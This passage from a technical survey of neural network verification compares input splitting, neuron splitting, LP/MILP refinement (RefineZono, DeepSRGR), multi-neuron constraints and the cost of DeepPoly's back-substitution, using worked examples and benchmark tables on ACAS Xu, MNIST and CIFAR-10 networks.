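However small the boxes are, the one at the corner (1, 1) contains points where x₁ − x₂ is positive and points where it is negative, so the second ReLU stays unstable there. ReluVal's monotonicity check does solve this example. The slope of x₇ with respect to x₁ is never negative, so x₇ reaches its maximum at x₁ = 1, where both ReLUs are stable and x₇ is always 2.

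The sign condition needs more care in deeper layers than the Neurify paper suggests. The paper writes a neuron's input as a single expression, but after the first relaxed layer Neurify has only a lower expression L and an upper expression U for that input. The sound constraints are L ≤ 0 for the off case and U > 0 for the on case. Using U ≤ 0 for the off case would discard inputs where the neuron is off but U is positive, and those inputs might include the only counterexample.

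Wang and colleagues prove that the bounds become exact once Neurify has split all n unstable neurons. Neuron splitting is therefore complete in exact arithmetic, although it can take up to 2^n cases.

### Solving times in 2018

Both papers use the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, designed for unmanned aircraft, as their main test. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as input, and scores five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

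The baseline was Reluplex, a 2017 verifier built on a specialised logical solver. These are the times in seconds for four of the 15 properties:

| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 443,560 (timeout) | 14,603 | 459 |
| 2 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 |
| 6 | 220,331 | 46.6 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2,556 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but the speedup ranged from about 1 to 24,580, with a median of 107. ReluVal's total time over the 15 properties was about an eighth of Reluplex's. Wang and colleagues also report that Neurify was 20 times faster than ReluVal on average, although the 15 ratios in their table average about 16. They credit the improvement to Neurify's tighter relaxation.

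The benefit of splitting neurons is clearer on an MNIST convolutional network with about 4,800 ReLUs. The table shows how many of 100 images timed out, and what Neurify concluded about the rest:

| Radius ε | Timeouts, relaxation alone | Timeouts, with refinement | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

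At ε = 5, refinement settled 46 more images, and nearly all the settled images were proved safe. At ε = 25, it settled 55 more, but all 55 had counterexamples, so the drop in timeouts there doesn't mean Neurify could prove more.

Neurify also checked whether the steering angle of a self-driving network with 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs changes by less than 30 degrees. It proved this for five of ten images at radius 1, one at radius 2 and none at radius 5.

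### Splitting a rotation by its angle

An image has too many pixels to split the range of each one, but some changes to an image depend on a single number, such as the angle of a rotation. Singh and colleagues split the range of angles to prove that a small MNIST network still recognises one image of the digit 3 after a rotation by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees, even if each pixel first changes by up to 0.001.

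DeepPoly needs an interval for each pixel, so the method first runs interval arithmetic on the rotation algorithm. The resulting box contains every rotated image, but also images whose pixels come from different angles. The number of these spurious images grows with the range of angles.

The method therefore divides the angles into batches and runs DeepPoly once for each. To tighten a batch's box, it divides the batch into smaller parts, computes a box for each part and takes the smallest box that contains them all. The paper reports four attempts:

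| Batches | Parts per batch | Time to compute the boxes | Time for DeepPoly | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | No |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | No |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | Yes |

The second attempt computed the pixel ranges precisely, but a single box can't cover 110 degrees of rotation without including many images that no rotation in that range produces. The third attempt used batches of only half a degree, but interval arithmetic was still too loose on some of them. The fourth attempt fixed both problems with 66,000 fast interval calculations and only 220 runs of DeepPoly.

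Singh and colleagues describe this as the first such proof for rotations with interpolated pixels. The proof covers one image and one network with 610 hidden neurons, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

### Which kind of splitting to use

Whether to split the input or a neuron depends mainly on how many input quantities vary independently. Bisecting each quantity once gives 32 boxes for five quantities, 1,024 for ten and about a billion for 30. A reasonable rule is to split the input when at most about ten quantities vary, and to split neurons otherwise. Leaving aside the tiny pixel changes, the rotation counts as one quantity, even though it changes all 784 pixels.

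Two exceptions follow from how the methods work. If only a few ReLUs are unstable, splitting them can be quicker even with two inputs, as in the x₇ example. If the network uses sigmoid or tanh, knowing the sign of a neuron's input doesn't make the activation function linear, so input splitting is simpler when few inputs vary.

Current practice largely follows this rule. The general method is now called *branch and bound*: it splits the problem into cases (branching) and runs an analysis such as DeepPoly on each one (bounding). *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a shift from splitting inputs to splitting ReLUs, because splitting ReLUs scales better to images. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and problems, and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

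The rules for choosing what to split resemble those of 2018. For inputs, *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes one rule that bisects the longest side of the box and another that also considers the output's sensitivity, much like ReluVal's influence score. For neurons, it would be ideal to try every split and keep the best, but this would require solving every candidate case, as Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. Popular rules such as BaBSR instead estimate the improvement from numbers the bounding step has already computed. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to learn which split to choose.

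*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) combines the two kinds of splitting by using the sign condition from a neuron split to shrink the input box. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. If the neuron is on, x₁ + x₂ must be at least 1, so neither input can be negative, which rules out three quarters of the box. The α,β-CROWN team added this technique in 2025. The team reports, in a description published by Kaulen and colleagues, that it reduced both problem size and running time by over 50% when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system is stable.

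Other tools combine the two directly. CORA, which came sixth in 2026, splits inputs and neurons at the same time. *BernBRS* (2026), a method for finding which inputs lead to a given set of outputs, scores both kinds of split and takes the better one. It can also split several neurons at once, producing at most 2p + 1 cases for p neurons instead of 3^p.

With either kind of split, a verifier runs the same analysis many times on one network, so a faster bounding step lets it complete more proofs in the same time. Singh and colleagues found this when they tested input splitting on GPUs in 2026.

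## Tightening the bounds with linear and integer programming

A verifier that uses splitting repeats the same analysis on smaller and smaller cases. It can also pass its constraints to an optimization solver, which often finds tighter bounds without further splitting. Linear programming (LP) minimizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) adds variables that must be whole numbers, which let it encode a ReLU exactly.

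### What back-substitution leaves out

Back-substitution also solves an LP with a single lower and a single upper constraint per neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes it as eliminating the variables one at a time. Over an input box, this greedy procedure gives the LP's exact optimum. DeepPoly loses precision earlier, when it drops one of the two lower edges of each triangle.

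An LP solver can keep both edges. Take ReLU(x) − x/2 again, with x in [−2, 1]. DeepPoly's area rule picks slope 0 and gets a lower bound of −1/2. The solver has y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and half of each adds up to y ≥ x/2, so its lower bound is 0. It chooses this mixture afresh for every bound, while DeepPoly fixes one slope per neuron. (By LP duality, the best possible slopes for one bound match the LP if both use the same l and u, which is why optimized slopes can replace a solver.)

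The MILP encoding of an unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u] and output y needs one extra variable a, which is 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ ua, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the third constraint forces y = 0, and the second then forces x ≤ 0, so the ReLU is off. If a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ x, so y = x and the ReLU is on. Now let a be any number from 0 to 1. A suitable a exists exactly when

y/u + (y − x)/(−l) ≤ 1,

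which rearranges to the upper edge of the triangle. The LP is therefore the MILP without the whole-number condition. A typical MILP solver starts from this LP and branches on a variable a that comes out fractional, which amounts to splitting a neuron.

The neuron x₇ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from the 12-neuron network separates the methods. Both inputs are in [−1, 1].

| Method | Bounds on x₇ |
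|---|---|
| DeepPoly, slope 1 | [−2, 3] |
| DeepPoly, slope 0 | [0, 3] |
| LP | [0, 3] |
| MILP | [0, 2] |

The LP removes the looseness caused by a poorly chosen lower slope, but it can't lower the upper bound, because the triangle relaxation has only one upper edge and DeepPoly already uses it.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues overcome this limit without integer variables. The triangle bounds a ReLU's output using only the ReLU's input, whereas they use the variables that feed that input. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂), this gives two upper bounds, 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂. The second is valid because x₁ is at most 1 and 1 + x₂ is never negative, and the first follows by symmetry. The triangle's upper edge, 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1, is the average of these two bounds. Similarly, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding the bounds 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂ gives x₇ ≤ 2, which is exact.

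A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many of these inequalities, but finding the one that a given point violates most takes only linear time, so a verifier can add them as needed. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues report that the fast version of their method, which still uses back-substitution, proves more properties than the full triangle LP.

### RefineZono: exact in the early layers, linear in the later ones

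A MILP's cost grows exponentially with the number of whole-number variables, as *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) notes, so verifiers ration them. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, do this layer by layer. Their tool, RefineZono, starts from DeepZ:

1. It leaves the first affine layer alone, because the interval for an affine function of a box is already exact.
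2. In the next few layers, it encodes the network up to that layer as a MILP, then minimizes and maximizes the input of each selected neuron.
3. In later layers, it does the same with the triangle LP, since the exact encoding grows with depth.
4. It can leave the last layers to DeepZ.

For the fully connected MNIST networks, RefineZono tightens the bounds with MILP in layers 2 to 4 and with LP in the rest. It skips neurons that are certain to be off. It ranks the others by the width of their interval and by the total size of their outgoing weights, adds the two ranks, and starts with the neurons that have the best combined rank. On one network, reversing this order produced two fewer proofs in about the same time.

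Each problem in the first group gets one second. The remaining candidates get half the average time that the first group took. A solver that runs out of time returns a looser bound, but the bound is still valid, so the analysis remains sound.

The new l and u replace the old ones before the next ReLU. Some ReLUs become stable, the rest get smaller relaxations, and the encodings of later layers use tighter bounds.

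The paper's toy network shows the sequence. Both inputs are in [0, 1]:

- p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- r = ReLU(p − q + 1) and s = ReLU(p − q − 1)
- o₁ = 2r + s + 1.25 and o₂ = r − s + 1

The property to verify is o₁ > o₂. DeepZ bounds p − q + 1 by [0.5, 3] and p − q − 1 by [−1.5, 1]. The MILP raises the lower bounds to 1 and −1. With these tighter bounds, the LP for the output layer proves that o₁ is at least 3.25 and o₂ is at most 3, so the property holds. DeepZ alone gives a lower bound of 1.65 for o₁ and an upper bound of 3.6 for o₂, which are too loose to prove it.

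DeepPoly doesn't need the solver here if it bounds the difference directly. The difference is r + 2s + 0.25, and DeepPoly's bounds are r ≥ 0.5 and s ≥ 0, so the difference is at least 0.75. Checking that a failed proof used a difference neuron can avoid unnecessary refinement.

#### Proof rates and times

Singh and colleagues compared the three verifiers on up to 100 images per network. "6 × 100" means six layers of 100 neurons, and the times are averages per image.

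| Network | L∞ radius | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono | RefineZono's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 × 100 | 0.02 | 31% | 47% | 67% | 194 s |
| MNIST 9 × 100 | 0.02 | 28% | 44% | 59% | 246 s |
| MNIST 6 × 200 | 0.015 | 13% | 32% | 39% | 567 s |
| MNIST 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 12% | 30% | 38% | 826 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 7% | 13% | 21% | 748 s |
| MNIST ConvBig (DiffAI) | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 80% | 193 s |
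| CIFAR-10 6 × 100 | 0.0012 | 31% | 46% | 46% | 765 s |

DeepPoly took under a second on each of the fully connected networks. RefineZono tied with DeepPoly on three other networks, all trained with DiffAI, and refinement added at most two percentage points on any of the four DiffAI networks. DiffAI training leaves few unstable neurons, which reduces the solver's work but also limits how much refinement can help.

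RefineZono becomes complete when it encodes the whole network as a MILP, adds the negated property, and runs the solver to the end. The property holds exactly when the constraints have no solution. The starting bounds still affect the running time, because the encoding contains l and u. On an MNIST network with three layers of 50 neurons, at radius 0.03, verification took 28 seconds per image with bounds from DeepZ and 123 seconds with bounds from interval arithmetic. With bounds from an LP, which are slower to compute, it took 35 seconds. All three versions proved 85% of the images robust. On one hard ACAS Xu property, RefineZono first cut the input region into 6,300 boxes and finished in 227 seconds, over four times faster than Neurify.

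### RefinePoly

RefinePoly applies the same refinement to DeepPoly and adds PRIMA's constraints on groups of neurons. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab documents a default limit of one second per LP or MILP. For fully connected networks, it recommends ten seconds and neuron-by-neuron refinement. For convolutional networks, it recommends encoding only the last one or two layers exactly, with at most 100 neurons and 250 seconds for the final MILP. A separate "complete" switch turns on the MILP for the whole network. Because of the time limits, the verifier may prove fewer properties on a slower processor with the same settings.

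At radius 0.015, RefinePoly verified 690 of 972 correctly classified images (71%) on a 6 × 200 MNIST network, at 224 seconds per image, and 624 of 950 (66%) on a 9 × 200 network, at 395 seconds per image. RefineZono verified 39% and 38% at the same radius. The two verifiers were tested on different numbers of images, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. RefinePoly's better starting bounds and PRIMA's constraints probably both contribute, but the documentation doesn't report their effects separately.

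### DeepSRGR: searching only where a counterexample could be

RefineZono tightens bounds that hold for the whole input region. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, tighten them only where the property might fail. Their tool, DeepSRGR, runs DeepPoly and then handles each unproved wrong class separately:

1. Add the negated property, for instance "the wrong class scores at least as high as the right one", to DeepPoly's constraints. The points that satisfy everything form the potential spurious region.
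2. If an LP solver finds that no such point exists, this class is done.
3. Otherwise, use LPs to find the smallest and largest value of every input and every unstable neuron inside the region.
4. Rerun DeepPoly with these narrower ranges. If its new bound contradicts the negated property, the region is empty and the class is done.
5. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the new constraints, for at most five rounds.

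The LPs use all three edges of each triangle. DeepSRGR starts with the classes that DeepPoly came closest to excluding. After excluding a class, it adds that fact to the constraints for the next class.

#### A worked example

The paper's example has y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The property is y₂ > y₁. The second ReLU is always on. The first has an input in [−2, 2], so y₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1, and DeepPoly gets

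y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 ≥ −0.5.

The triangle LP would also return −0.5, since this bound uses only the upper edge.

Now suppose that y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0. Then 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 can't be positive either, so x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3. Within the box, this leaves only a small triangle of inputs, and the LPs give

- x₁ in [−1, 0]
- x₂ in [−1, −2/3]
- x₁ − x₂ in [−1/3, 1]

With the narrower interval, the upper line for the first ReLU becomes y₁ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25. DeepPoly's second run gives

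y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25 ≥ 0.25.

This contradicts y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0, so the property holds on the original box.

#### Why local bounds prove a global property

The bounds from the second run are false for most of the input box. For example, the input (1, 1) lies outside the new ranges for x₁ and x₂. The proof is still valid because it works by contradiction. A real counterexample would satisfy both DeepPoly's original constraints, which are sound, and the negated property. It would therefore lie in the region and satisfy every bound computed there. If those bounds rule it out, no counterexample exists. Inputs outside the region need no further check because the original analysis already showed that the property holds for them.

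The number 0.25 applies only to the hypothetical counterexamples, so it is not a margin for the whole box. For other inputs, it follows only that y₂ − y₁ is positive. A user who needs a certified margin, for example to absorb rounding errors, has to include it in the property from the start.

Bounds from a solver can break DeepPoly's invariant, so Yang and colleagues include the concrete bounds in the definition of γ, as Singh, Sarita and colleagues do.

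A 2020 preprint by Yang and colleagues narrows the region further. The network is continuous and classifies the centre of the box correctly, so the two scores must be equal somewhere between the centre and any counterexample, and it is enough to search the points where they are equal. The published version omits this step but reports the same numbers for the main experiment, where, according to the preprint, the step was used. Anyone trying to reproduce the results should test both versions.

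#### Results on MNIST

DeepSRGR certified larger radii than DeepPoly for each of three images on seven fully connected networks. The gain was between 10% and 38%, and was smallest on the network with nine layers of 200. The main experiment used 50 images per network:

| Network | L∞ radius | DeepPoly | DeepSRGR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 s |
| 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 s |
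| 6 × 200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 s |
| 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 s |

The slowest single image took over 17 hours, while DeepPoly needed at most 100 seconds on the same network.

Yang and colleagues reran the 15 failures on the smallest of these networks with up to 20 rounds and proved only two more. They proved no others with up to 50 rounds. An average of 103 ReLUs had become stable in the regions that the extra rounds eliminated. In the regions that remained after all 50 rounds, the average was under nine, and no ReLU changed after the ninth round. An implementation can therefore stop once the rounds no longer make ReLUs stable.

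An unfinished run is still useful if the user can tolerate some errors. Every counterexample lies inside the shrunken input box, so the fraction of inputs that fail is at most the box's volume divided by the original volume. In the worked example, the first round of LPs cuts the box to a twelfth of its area, so at least 91.7% of the inputs are known to be safe before DeepPoly runs again. Yang and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu networks at radii slightly too large for DeepPoly to verify. In over 75% of the cases, DeepSRGR's upper bound on the fraction of inputs that fail was less than a tenth of DeepPoly's.

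### Constraints that join several neurons

A multi-neuron constraint is a linear inequality that involves the inputs and outputs of two or more activation neurons. It can exclude combinations of values that the neurons' individual relaxations allow. PRIMA generates such constraints for many groups of neurons, which takes time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, from May 2026, generates them for only two or three neurons at a time.

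Its example has two inputs in [−1, 1]:

- a = |x₁ + 1|, b = |2x₁ − 3x₂| and c = |x₂|
- p = a + b − c and q = 2 − a + b − 5c
- output = 26.1 − ReLU(p) − 3·ReLU(q)

(The matrix used here is from the paper's appendix and produces the published numbers. The one in the main text has a sign error.) The property to prove is that the output is never negative. DeepPoly bounds the output by [−0.15, 40.1], which is too loose to prove the property. The new method proves it with bounds of [0.1, 26.1].

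The two ends of the interval improve for different reasons. DeepPoly uses slope 1 for both ReLUs, so its lower lines allow negative ReLU outputs, which raises the upper end to 40.1. Requiring both outputs to be nonnegative lowers it to 26.1, without any multi-neuron constraint.

The lower end, which decides the proof, does need one. DeepPoly has p in [−1, 7] and q in [−5, 7], and its upper lines are

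ReLU(p) − (7/8)p ≤ 0.875 and ReLU(q) − (7/12)q ≤ 2.917.

Each line is tight only at the ends of its interval. When q reaches 7, a = 0, b = 5 and c = 0, so p is 5, which is inside its interval. The two left-hand sides therefore can't reach their maxima together, and their sum is at most about 3.54, whereas the separate lines allow 3.79. With this constraint, the worst case is ReLU(p) = 5 and ReLU(q) = 7, which gives 26.1 − 5 − 21 = 0.1.

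To find such constraints, the method first runs DeepPoly. It then scores the unstable neurons by how much they seem to loosen the output bounds and picks two or three from one layer. For each chosen combination of neurons, it computes the constraint's constant separately for every on/off pattern and keeps the loosest, so that the constraint holds for all of them. Finally, it adds the constraints to an LP that tightens the bounds throughout the network.

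#### Benchmark results

The paper adds the method to Marabou, a verifier that searches over the cases of each activation function. The method replaces only Marabou's first bound computation, which normally uses DeepPoly. The test used 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. The last column shows the results of applying the same kind of constraint to nearly all unstable neurons.

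| Activations and size | Queries | DeepPoly | Two or three neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total solved | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

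The 49% improvement is uneven, since 65 of the 99 additional queries come from one network. None of the six networks uses only plain ReLUs, so the table provides little information about the networks that most of the other methods were tested on.

When the LP step ran without multi-neuron constraints, Marabou solved 194 queries, fewer than with DeepPoly, so the improvement comes from the constraints. With randomly chosen neurons, Marabou still solved 273 queries, so having a few joint constraints matters more than having the best ones. The method repeats its steps up to ten times, but a single pass solved 298 queries, only three fewer than the full method.

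### What an additional proof costs

Dividing the average time per image by the increase in the proof rate gives the cost of each proof that DeepPoly couldn't find. RefineZono and DeepSRGR have results for three networks of the same sizes:

| Network | RefineZono: gain over DeepPoly | Time per additional proof | DeepSRGR: gain over DeepPoly | Time per additional proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 100 | 20 points | 16 minutes | 24 points | 2.0 hours |
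| 6 × 200 | 7 points | 2.2 hours | 22 points | 7.8 hours |
| 9 × 200 | 8 points | 2.9 hours | 22 points | 11.3 hours |

The comparison is rough because the networks, computers and radii differ, and because RefineZono used Gurobi, a commercial solver, while DeepSRGR used the open-source CBC. But for both methods, running time rises steeply with network size.

A fair comparison in the Marabou experiment has to include the time spent on queries that timed out. If every unsolved query used its full 235 minutes, the total running time per solved query was about 3 hours with DeepPoly and 44 minutes with the added constraints. Refinement saves time here because it happens once and shortens a long search. On easy queries it usually only adds overhead, so DeepPoly alone finishes sooner.

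Solvers also weaken the soundness guarantee. Szász and colleagues warn that solvers' heuristics can break soundness. Yang and colleagues ignored rounding errors because sound linear programming was too slow for their experiments.

After a failed proof, a sensible first step is to solve one LP for each wrong class not yet ruled out, using the bounds already computed. This needs no integer variables and shows whether the lower slopes caused the failure. If the LP's bound is no better than DeepPoly's, as with the upper bound on x₇, better slopes won't help unless they also tighten the intermediate bounds. MILPs are then worth trying for the early layers of a fully connected network with up to about a thousand neurons, or for only the last layers of a convolutional network.

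DeepSRGR suits properties that the verifier narrowly fails to prove, with only one or two wrong classes left to rule out, because the negated property then excludes most of the input region. Multi-neuron constraints are most promising when unstable neurons in the same layer share many inputs and verification would otherwise require hours of splitting.

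## What back-substitution costs and when it can stop early

DeepPoly is fast on small fully connected networks, but it took about 41 hours to analyze a single image on ResNet18, a network with skip connections, 18 layers and 558,000 neurons (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, 2021). Most of that time goes into back-substitution, whose running time grows with the square of the depth and the cube of the width.

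### Counting the operations

In a fully connected network with L affine layers and at most N neurons in each layer, including the input, carrying one neuron's row of coefficients back towards the input takes at most N² multiplications at each affine layer and N at each ReLU layer. Back-substitution for one neuron therefore takes O(L·N²) operations, as Singh and colleagues state in the DeepPoly paper.

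A layer has up to N such neurons, and their rows form a matrix. Moving this matrix back through one affine layer takes N³ multiplications. Layer k has k − 1 affine layers before it, so the whole network needs

0 + 1 + … + (L − 1) = L(L − 1)/2

matrix products. That gives the total of O(L²·N³) that Müller and colleagues derive for DeepPoly. Doubling the depth makes the analysis about four times as expensive, and doubling the width makes it eight times as expensive.

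A forward symbolic pass visits each layer once. It stores N expressions in the d network inputs, and each affine step costs N²·d, so the total is O(L·N²·d). If we count upper and lower bounds separately in both methods, back-substitution costs

1 + (L − 2)N/(2d)

times as much as the forward pass. Here are the numbers of multiplications for three sizes of network, without the output layer:

| Network | One ordinary evaluation | Forward symbolic pass | Back-substitution |
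|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 50, 5 inputs (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 125,000 | 2.6 million |
| 6 layers of 100, 784 inputs (MNIST) | 128,000 | 78 million | 98 million |
| 34 layers of 28,000, 3,072 inputs (CIFAR-10) | 2.6 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^16 |

The forward pass takes 21 times less computation than back-substitution on the ACAS Xu network but saves little on the MNIST one, where an expression in the 784 inputs is much longer than an expression in 100 neurons. The last row describes a hypothetical network with about as many neurons as the largest one that Müller and colleagues tested. Their network is convolutional, so it lacks most of the possible connections and needs much less computation.

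### Why the hidden layers dominate

Proving robustness for ten classes takes nine rows, one for each difference between outputs. On the largest network in the table, those nine rows account for about a hundred-thousandth of the multiplications. The analysis uses almost all the rest to bound hidden neurons, because it needs l and u for every ReLU before it can choose that ReLU's bounding lines. It must also finish each layer before starting the next, since later substitutions use those lines.

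Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, also works backwards through the weight matrices, but it starts from a single number, the training loss, so it carries one row and makes one pass. According to *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, if evaluating the network once takes r operations, interval arithmetic takes O(r), a backward pass from m outputs takes O(m·r), and a forward symbolic pass with d perturbed inputs takes O(d·r). Computing a gradient is the case m = 1. DeepPoly makes a backward pass from every hidden layer, with m equal to the layer's width.

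### Dropping neurons whose sign is settled

Many of these rows are unnecessary. Once a neuron's bounds show that its ReLU is stable, more substitution might narrow the interval but can't improve the ReLU's symbolic bounds, so the verifier can drop the row. GPUPoly does this in the following order:

1. Run interval arithmetic through the network to get first bounds for every hidden neuron.
2. At the next ReLU layer, copy only the rows of neurons that still look unstable into a smaller matrix, and note which neurons they belong to.
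3. Substitute backwards, computing new concrete bounds at regular points along the way. Drop each row as soon as its neuron's sign is settled.
4. Store the new bounds, update the later layers with another interval pass, and return to step 2.

In the 12-neuron network, interval arithmetic already puts x₇ in [0, 4], so GPUPoly does not back-substitute for it. Full back-substitution would narrow the interval to [0, 3], but both intervals are nonnegative, so the next ReLU gets the same bounds, x₉ = x₇.

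GPUPoly can stop back-substitution early for stable neurons and still give the same final result as DeepPoly, because a full substitution to the input uses only symbolic bounds, and a stable ReLU's symbolic bounds don't depend on the exact values of l and u. Every neuron that stays unstable still gets the full substitution. Both methods also find the same neurons stable, because under DeepPoly's invariant, stopping early never gives a tighter bound than continuing.

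The equality can fail if an implementation breaks the invariant by storing 0 as the lower bound of every ReLU output and keeps the best bound from any step. Suppose a later neuron computes r − x₉, where r is the output of a ReLU with slope 1 whose input lies in [−1.5, 2] and doesn't depend on x₁ or x₂. Full substitution gives a lower bound of −1.5 − 3 = −4.5. Stopping at r and x₉ gives 0 − 3 = −3 with the tight interval for x₉ and −4 with the loose one. Both bounds are sound, but dropping the row for x₇ has loosened the result from −3 to −4.

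The time this saves depends on how many neurons are stable. GPUPoly's median time on a ResNet18 with PGD training was 397 seconds. On a ResNet18 with DiffAI training, which leaves few unstable neurons, it was 16.9 milliseconds, even though the radius was almost 16 times as large. Müller and colleagues attribute such differences to early termination. When early termination fails on one of these robustly trained networks, the run can take orders of magnitude longer than the median, so the median is a poor guide for setting a time limit. In the worst case, GPUPoly does every substitution in full, and the additional interval passes add very little time.

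Two other methods reduce computation without losing precision. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) removes stable neurons from the network before verification starts, which reduces N. VeriNet, a verifier based on symbolic intervals, proved 25.9% more properties with this reduction and ran 1.65 times as fast on average. SkipPoly, a variant of DeepPoly from Singh, Sarita and colleagues' paper on the Neuton compiler, writes each bound in terms of neurons two layers back instead of one. This loses no precision if the skipped neurons are affine, because their upper and lower bounds are the same expression. SkipPoly matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks in the paper and was at least as fast on 16 of them.

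### Stopping early or skipping neurons

Every expression that back-substitution produces is a valid bound, so a verifier can stop at any layer and substitute the concrete bounds stored there. Limiting back-substitution to p layers reduces the total running time from O(L²·N³) to O(p·L·N³). For a network with 34 layers of equal width, a limit of four layers reduces the number of matrix products from 561 to 126.

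The DeepPoly paper suggests either doing this or substituting all the way back for only some neurons, but it doesn't specify which ones. CROWN-IBP is an extreme case of the second option. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes it as using intervals for all the hidden neurons and making one backward pass for the final margin.

The loss of precision can be so large that the verifier proves nothing. On a normally trained MNIST network with six layers of 500 neurons, Müller and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP proved robustness for none of 9,844 images, while GPUPoly proved it for 7,291. On a network trained with CROWN-IBP's own bounds, CROWN-IBP proved 9,332 of 9,820 images and GPUPoly proved 9,338. Loose bounds on hidden neurons can also slow verification later. *Clip-and-Verify* points out that they weaken the relaxation in every case of a branch-and-bound search,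 which leads to more splitting.

### Summarizing blocks of layers

Zhong and colleagues instead reduce the number of steps needed to substitute back to the input. Their tool, BBPoly, divides the network into blocks of, for example, three affine layers. At the end of each block, it stores the bounds of the block's last layer in terms of the block's first layer. Later substitutions use this *block summary* to cross the block in one step. BBPoly can also delete the symbolic bounds inside the block to save memory.

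Jumping alone only divides the number of steps by a constant, so the cost is still O(L²·N³). Zhong and colleagues reduce it to O(L·N³) in two ways. The first is to limit the number of steps. Each jump counts as one step, so back-substitution reaches further back than it would in plain DeepPoly under the same limit. The second is to write every summary in terms of the network's inputs, so back-substitution from a later layer only has to reach the start of that layer's block before jumping straight to the input.

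The jumps lose precision for the same reason as a forward pass. In the 12-neuron network, a summary of the first two affine layers gives

x₇ ≤ x₁ + 2 and x₈ ≤ −0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.

(BBPoly chooses slope 1 in a tie.) Substituting these into x₁₁ ≤ x₇ + 0.5x₈ + 2 gives

x₁₁ ≤ 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 4.5 ≤ 6,

while going layer by layer gives 5.5, because the terms in x₆ can still partly cancel. If every block had only one layer, summaries over the input would turn DeepPoly into a forward pass.

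#### What the summaries saved and lost

Zhong and colleagues compared both kinds of summary with the CPU version of DeepPoly on 100 images per network, with three affine layers in each block and no limit on the number of steps. The table shows one radius for each network, with the number of images proved and the average time per image:

| Network | L∞ radius | DeepPoly | Block summaries | Summaries over the input |
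|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 9 × 200 | 0.01 | 67 (3.6 s) | 18 (3.2 s) | 12 (3.1 s) |
| MNIST 6 × 500 | 0.025 | 71 (8.8 s) | 58 (6.7 s) | 55 (6.7 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.12 | 93 (34 s) | 92 (19 s) | 91 (18 s) |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.16 | 28 (149 s) | 10 (85 s) | 6 (83 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 0.008 | 24 (91 s) | 21 (42 s) | 21 (38 s) |

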